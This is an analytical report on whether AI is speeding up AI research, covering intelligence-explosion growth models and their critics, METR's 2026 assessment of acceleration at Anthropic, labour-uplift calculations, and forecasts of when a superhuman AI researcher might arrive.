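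Models that predict an explosion make very different assumptions about how much additional research labour speeds up progress. Naam points out that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

The obvious counterexample is OpenAI's 88-hour run in which around 10,000 agents working in parallel solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. Finding out would require repeating the run with 100 agents, or with one agent and more time.

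Naam's evidence also comes from today's agents. Epoch AI's *Why Future AI Agents Will Be Trained to Work Together* predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork, partly because an agent that does five independent subtasks in sequence has to keep the text of the first four in its context while it works on the fifth. If so, today's results understate what later groups of agents could do. Naam acknowledges this possibility and says he has less experimental data than he would like.

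His argument covers only the number of agents. Better software also makes each agent more capable, and Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of r for that reason. Improving the researchers could therefore sustain a loop even if adding more of them were nearly useless.

### Progress at a rising price

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but they argue that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They think this makes an explosion less likely, but they do not rule one out.

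In the growth model, ideas getting harder to find means only that β is greater than 0, and an explosion is still possible as long as β stays below λ. If r is 1.2, for example, each doubling of software efficiency supplies 100 per cent more AI labour, but the next doubling requires only 78 per cent more effort, so the loop accelerates even though research keeps getting harder. To rule out an explosion, the analysts would need to show that β exceeds λ.

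A rising price of progress is also weaker evidence than it seems if progress is measured in ECI points. In the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use, each point takes about 17 per cent more compute, or an equivalent gain in software efficiency. Whatever the value of r, a company that made progress only by adding compute would see the price of a point rise by 17 per cent each time, unless chips got cheaper.

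When ideas get harder to find, an industry usually needs more researchers to keep up its rate of progress. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management cites Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring. AI companies could do the same until they ran out of people or money. If their own models can do the research, they don't depend on hiring, and the dispute is over whether the models improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

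### Doubts about runaway growth in general

Some sceptics' objections apply to an intelligence explosion at any date. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. His reasons for doubt are that good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can hold back a whole process, hardware has physical limits, and intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He finds the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom too weak to support such an extraordinary claim.

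Thorstad comes closer than most to rejecting an explosion altogether, but he argues that the hypothesis is unsupported, which doesn't make it false. Davidson and Houlden have since estimated r, which had only been assumed, but their range extends well to either side of the threshold for an explosion, so his objection still has some force.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns in chess, and according to the post, it is very plausible that designing machines is similar. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, going from a thousand units of intelligence to a million merely doubles that speed, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly.

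The example shows that an explosion does not follow from Good's premises alone, but the example depends heavily on the units used. Chess ratings are already logarithmic. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one, so a straight line on this scale can represent exponential growth in playing strength.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a narrower objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In some economic models, capabilities become infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this is harder to achieve than those models suggest, because the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

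Suppose instead that every generation takes three months, and that the first doubles capabilities, the second quadruples them, the third multiplies them by eight, and so on. Growth keeps getting faster but never becomes infinite on any date. Even so, capabilities grow about 69-billion-fold in two years. Ord's result therefore makes an intelligence explosion much less likely if the term means infinite growth, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but offers little reassurance if it means years of progress within months.

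*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively until about 2015, when the market became saturated, and an invasive species stops spreading once it has filled the available territory. That is surely right, but it doesn't show how far off the limit is for AI. Davidson and Houlden's admittedly speculative estimate is that software could become at least a million times as efficient before reaching its limit.

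Friction could also limit progress well before any ceiling does. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development but that more agents and more compute will bring more loss and repetition. It predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but that socially destabilising changes will still come within a few years.

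### Slow adoption and unreliable systems

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the spread of AI to that of electricity, which took decades to transform factories because people had to develop uses for it, adopt them, and reorganise work around them. They argue that better models do little to speed up these steps. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence.

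In a later article written with the *AI 2027* forecasters, they agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will do so that soon.

*What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a post on Noahpinion, describes a pattern that analysts who doubt an explosion is near would predict. AI has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, but long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than a decade ago. The post mentions two possible explanations. One is that governance and other frictions hold the economy back, in which case research inside an AI company could still advance quickly. The other is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, which would slow the research too.

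The main weakness of the argument from slow adoption is that AI companies use their own products, so a feedback loop inside one of them doesn't have to wait for hospitals or haulage firms to adopt AI. But slow adoption would still reduce the revenue that pays for chips, and it could cut off a supply of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that companies can generate practice problems for mathematics and code almost without limit, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. They can't do the same for work in the physical world, and AI will probably need new methods to learn from as few examples as people do.

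Mukunda's main argument is also about what happens outside software. Los Alamos gathered some of the best physicists alive, but it accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 per cent went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The Korea Times piece concludes that bottlenecks will limit what very intelligent machines can achieve, and that they will achieve most where feedback is fast and clear. AI software research may well provide such feedback, so the argument applies more to what would follow an explosion than to whether one could start.

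Gary Marcus has long criticised language models as unreliable, and unreliability matters for automated research because errors compound. Naam reports that OpenAI's models completed 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, without human help. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and a single failure ruined it, the models would finish 22 per cent of projects. This is a worst case, because agents can notice some mistakes and try again.

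Marcus also keeps a list, drawn from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, of ten things AI should be able to do if it is as good as the best humans. By his count, current systems can do no more than two. He also questions whether there will ever be a single decisive moment, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI advances unevenly along them. But the feedback loop only requires AI to be very good at AI research, and an uneven AI could be. Failing most of Marcus's tests is therefore much weaker evidence about AI's research ability than about its general ability.

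### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with nearly all of this. According to Brian Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows*, Patel said in a video essay posted on 13 November that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are "only a couple of years away", and possibly a couple of months. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but had solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years later. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models do best, where persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields lead to many easy discoveries. He also thinks it can be checked just as well, so developers can give models thousands of rounds of practice with right and wrong answers.

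A computer can check a proof written in a formal language easily and with near certainty. Some AI research is almost as easy to check. An engineer can quickly tell whether a program runs faster with the same output, or whether a new method trains a small model in less time. But a company may have to train a model thousands of times larger to learn whether the method also helps at that scale, and people have to use a system for real work to learn whether higher benchmark scores mean it is more useful.

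Patel's method depends on cheap checks. A thousand practice rounds cost $1,000 if each check costs a dollar, and $1 billion if each check requires a million-dollar training run. Developers can train on small experiments and hope the skill carries over to larger ones, but it may not, because Gundlach found that algorithms improved at different rates at different scales.

Patel's own interviews contain evidence against the analogy. In his introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel observed that confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's, and it survived through a kind of judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a training exercise. In a later interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalled once asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that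 could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be generally intelligent. Sanderson had predicted that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now says he was right.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a more direct test by researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, a $3,000 budget and access to specialised chips. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the findings without help. But the papers' original authors, grading the results as conference reviewers would, gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

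The agents failed mainly at judgement, struggling to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and to recognise dead ends. Automated review tools flagged many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly failed to fix them. The test can't establish much about AI research as a whole, because it involved only two papers and the graders had already answered the same questions their own way. Opus 4.8 is also no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

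AI models' judgement may be improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that compared decisions about AI research made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own models, and choosing well at one decision point is easier than directing a project for months. But if companies can score such decisions easily, they can also train models on them, and more of AI research would then resemble mathematics in the way Patel expects.

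## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Earlier figures came mostly from the AI companies themselves. But Anthropic withheld from the public much of the evidence that persuaded METR. And according to data from OpenAI and Google, models there reliably finish only short research tasks without help.

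### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic let METR see records that outsiders almost never get. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a list that includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, training compute, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they never asked to. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable,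 before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate is for tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work.

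### Where the factor of two comes from

The published part of the case uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so it can put models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It can therefore keep tracking progress after models answer nearly everything on one benchmark correctly. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

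| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters more as tests become too easy, because with few hard questions left, the measured gap between two strong models depends heavily on how hard the remaining questions are assumed to be.

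METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with rivals is misleading. A fairly small error in the baseline would produce the difference. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 36 per cent higher than the AECI indicates, 1.9 becomes 1.4. METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons its estimate may be too high, and Naam thinks much of the acceleration in public data was Anthropic catching up with the leading companies.

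The unreleased models strengthen METR's case because their scores make a lasting change of pace more plausible. The public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three further models finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the gap between METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's 1.7 to these models.

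Anthropic's estimates have been close to METR's, but its public statements have sounded more cautious. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which does not rule out a doubling.

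With this much uncertainty, there is no real difference between 1.9 and "not yet 2". Anthropic may also be slow to notice changes. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company warned investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to detect significant accelerations until after they happened. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic revised the filing eight days later to treat its own policy threshold for dramatic acceleration as already met.

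### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that would mean it would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling its training compute faster than before.

That figure is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff have no consensus on AI's share of the speedup. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR replies that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is not conclusive, because a company that kept hiring faster than before could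 also keep up its faster pace for a year. METR had the headcount figures to check this, but its readers don't have them.

AI could plausibly speed up research by letting staff test more ideas. Another researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because a single idea could take a day or two of work, but with AI's help they test many more. Most of the help is like this, with people deciding what to do and AI assisting them. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

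METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next twelve months, and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR is not confident in its current view.

METR's summary, available in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also lists reasons the estimate may be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further recently, AI may soon take over more research tasks, and AECI growth has at times understated how fast real-world effects were growing.

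### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure. They can examine the AECI estimate, but that is only part of what persuaded METR.

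Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His worry about helping rivals is reasonable, but it applies much less to a figure for how fast algorithms have improved than to the methods that produced the speedup.

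Even full publication might not have ended the disagreement. METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

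### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate this labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. She is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

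1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra speed. Suppose each used to contribute half of progress. Doubling the total then means tripling the software half. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and about AI's share of it.
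2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, as in the half-and-half formula of the growth model. If compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour must increase by the square of the software speedup, so 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. The uplift therefore has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of acceleration, Cotra thinks it may need to be about 10.

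She means a tenfold speedup, as though every researcher lived through ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less.

Cotra's last step is the loosest, but the growth model can be used to quantify it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort used to triple every year, and that this kept software improving at a steady rate. If software now improves twice as fast, effort must grow ninefold a year, so after one year it is three times the old trend. The doubled pace also needs twice the effort, which brings the total to six times the old trend. If labour has to supply the whole increase, the uplift is six squared, or 36.

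The table repeats this calculation for other cases.

| How long the faster pace has lasted | Software improves 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just begun | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Three months | 7 | 14 | 27 |
| Six months | 12 | 32 | 81 |
| One year | 36 | 170 | 730 |

An uplift of 10 is reasonable if AI has caused the faster pace for only a few months, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Under the model, AI could have doubled the pace on its own since October 2025 only with an uplift far above anything Anthropic's staff report, so either the model is wrong or AI did not double the pace on its own over that period.

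The result also depends on how well labour can replace compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the starting range of 4 to 9 falls to about 3 to 6. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour can at most double the pace of progress, so AI could not make software improve 2.5 times as fast merely by speeding up researchers. It would also have to reduce the compute that experiments need, or something other than AI would have to contribute.

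### Staff estimates and lines of code

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 reported by Anthropic's staff. The agreement only weakly supports her calculation, because other reasonable inputs could have produced 4 or 80.

The figure of 12 is also uncertain. It is an average from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. METR considers such answers very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and individual productivity differs from the company's overall pace. Staff had reported half that speedup a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, and about a fourfold speedup in April. Cotra's third step requires a rising speedup, but the higher answers could also reflect growing enthusiasm.

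The April figure had already attracted doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, a fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The post judged this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

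Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR's earlier trial found that experienced open-source developers were 20 per cent slower with AI tools in the first half of 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of those who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The earlier result is weak evidence about current models, and the new trial does not give a reliable estimate to replace it.

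Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025, though it concedes that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies an uplift above 2 if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding contributes a third of research output, in the same sense that labour contributes half in Cotra's formula, then eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

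Anthropic has published other figures that look more dramatic. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. No outsider has audited these figures. The speed test also has a clear, measurable goal, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

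Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, gave another measure in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). He said that Claude led about zero per cent of the process of building a new model at the start of 2026, 3 per cent by March and 26 per cent by August. That share rose steeply, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI took a quarter of the work entirely off people's hands, the same staff could do about a third more. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from the work that people still lead, which agrees with what METR heard about AI acting mainly as an assistant.

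### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses a different measure, the length of research task at which AI models succeed 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI published data in September and November on how often its models succeed at tasks of different lengths set by its own staff, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart for one period. From these data, Naam calculates a length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

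He compares these with METR's time horizons. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that METR built the original measure by combining three sets of tasks and timing people doing them. The tasks ranged from steps that take a software developer a second to research problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

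For the newest models, Naam gives larger gaps of 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. The corresponding benchmark horizons are roughly nine and six hours, but nobody measured them directly. He inferred them from capability scores, using the rule of thumb that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The rule held for models that METR had tested but may not hold for others. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in a similar way and estimated tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

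Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled people, and someone who knows a project well can be up to ten times as fast. A nine-hour benchmark task might therefore take an insider less than one hour. But even if Naam's gaps are divided by ten to account for this, the benchmark horizons are still three to four times too long.

Real tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If vague instructions and broken tools ruin 15 per cent of all requests, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, and it may manage that only on quite short tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but it relies on guesses about how many requests were bound to fail.

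Neither point explains Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon lengthened far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. A constant difference in timing would not cause that, but a change in the mix of tasks might. If researchers give a better model harder half-hour tasks, its success rate at half an hour can stay flat even though the model has improved. OpenAI also revised its method between the two releases. But it is equally possible that the benchmarks measure skills that matter less and less in real research.

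### Can both sets of figures be true?

METR's and Naam's findings can both be true because they measure different things at different companies. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve at well-specified tasks. Naam's figures measure how much OpenAI's and Google's models can do alone in messy conditions. An assistant can save a lot of time even if it can't work alone for long.

An AI model with an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a researcher 15 minutes. That is enough to speed up work on such tasks substantially. Suppose writing the request takes one minute, checking the result takes another, and the researcher does the whole task by hand when the model fails. The average time is then 2 minutes plus a fifth of 15, or 5 minutes, so the researcher works three times as fast.

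A tenfold uplift is harder to reconcile with such short horizons. Even if the model in this example never failed, the two minutes of instructing and checking would limit the gain to a factor of 7.5. To do better, researchers would have to hand over work that runs for hours, or supervise many agents at once without spending much time on each. They would also need a similar gain in work that requires judgement, because Cotra's uplift covers everything a researcher does. Anthropic's unreleased models may be good enough for this. If they are no better at unsupervised work than OpenAI's, either the uplift is well below 10 or something other than faster researchers explains part of the doubling.

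The most informative number would be how much less compute Anthropic needs each year to train a model of fixed capability. Cotra's calculation predicts that the compute needed is now falling two to three times as fast as before. If it is, the doubling is not just an artefact of the index, whatever the models' horizons. If software has improved only slightly faster than before, the AECI probably overstates the company's progress. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are redacted.

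Anthropic could also publish its models' success rates on real research tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI has. Ideally the set of tasks would be fixed, so that changes in what staff delegate do not distort the trend. Long time horizons on these tasks would support a large uplift, while horizons of about 15 minutes would support Naam's reading of what the models can do and make the staff's figure of 12 hard to believe.

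A company could measure the uplift directly by running a trial on whole teams. Few researchers would agree to give up AI, but more might accept a model from six months earlier. Comparing their discoveries with those of teams using the newest model would show how much the newer model adds. Such a trial would take months and slow the company's progress somewhat.

For METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. Outsiders can study these records without a company's permission, but the records would miss any discoveries that Anthropic keeps to itself.

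## When do forecasters expect AI to take over AI research?

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, in one member's case by about three years. All its forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI), on a demanding definition, would arrive, and the median expert gave 2050.

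Other dates come from quite different kinds of sources. The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who submits one. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. OpenAI has set a target, which it restated in September in *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
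| Lifland and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Not stated separately |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year | Acceleration compounds |
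| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | A target, with no probability |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
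| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

The panel's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that it does, so they thought there was very roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050.

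All the November rows come from people who had read METR's report, most of whom were already worried about AI. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, belongs in this group, although he gave no date for automated research. According to Mother Jones, he saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The consensus even among people who work on AI safety, though, is that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

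### Surveys, crowds and targets

In a survey or panel, each person gives dates or probabilities and the organisers report the median. Respondents can allow for wars, regulation, or obstacles that nobody has modelled. But the median comes without reasoning that anyone could check, and it depends on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, the median dates for machines doing every task better than people and for machines being able to do every occupation are 69 years apart. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that reach the first milestone should also reach the second. The same survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027.

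Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers as news arrives. Their October 2032 date is for a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car and pass as human in a two-hour text conversation with judges who are trying to identify the AI. A company could automate AI research without building a system that can assemble the car.

OpenAI's target describes what the company is trying to build. Its "automated AI researcher" would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the target while still depending on its human researchers. In September the company said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

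A second report under the same title, published in November, gives some idea of how far OpenAI is from the AI Futures Project's milestones. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. The test for an Automated Coder is whether a company would give up all its software engineers. The two questions are only loosely comparable, because teams also include people who don't mainly write software and the trade offered to researchers was hypothetical.

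Research judgement seems further off. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on later training stages and safety still credited people with all the ideas.

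### From METR's estimate to a date

The AI Futures Project starts from an estimate that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. This follows fairly directly from METR's numbers. If progress now runs at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

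| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to match 1.7 | Simulated histories of AI progress | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each capability point helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
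| Davidson's toy model | A software-only feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

**Research taste.** The AI Futures Project measures AI's research taste on a scale of human researchers. In its model, every three standard deviations above the median researcher multiplies taste by 3.7. If AI's recent progress on this scale continues in a straight line, it reaches the level a SAR needs in 2027. The date is this early even without further acceleration because the recent pace is already well above the historical one. The scale is the weak point of this extrapolation. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, but nobody can check whether that number is meaningful, because no human has ever been anywhere near that good.

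**Labour uplift.** Anthropic's staff estimated their speedup at about 4x in April and 12x in October. If it kept tripling every six months, it would be nearly 500x by mid-2028, the date this method gives for a SAR. If staff always overstate their speedup by a factor of two, the date slips by only about four months. The delay would be much longer if the exaggeration were growing. For example, if the real speedup went from 2x to 4x while the reported one went from 4x to 12x, it would take until early 2030 to get near 500x.

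Lifland and colleagues think an exponential trend may be too cautious because it leaves out automation's effect on the pace of progress. They also think the self-reports may be too optimistic.

Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research and development is at each level of automation. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 3 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, an S-shaped curve is a natural way to extend the trend. Fitted to those two figures alone, the curve reaches 90 per cent around March 2027, 99 per cent that summer, and 99.9 per cent around the end of the year. The forecast date therefore depends a good deal on how complete the automation has to be. People also still supervise the work that Claude leads. A company would have to be able to do without that supervision before it would willingly give up its human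 researchers.

Lifland and colleagues argue that the gain in research effort from each ECI point must have been growing recently, and they extend that growth in a straight line. They get December 2027 if the staff's self-reports are accurate. If AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago, the same total gain happened in less time, so the line is steeper and the date moves up to July.

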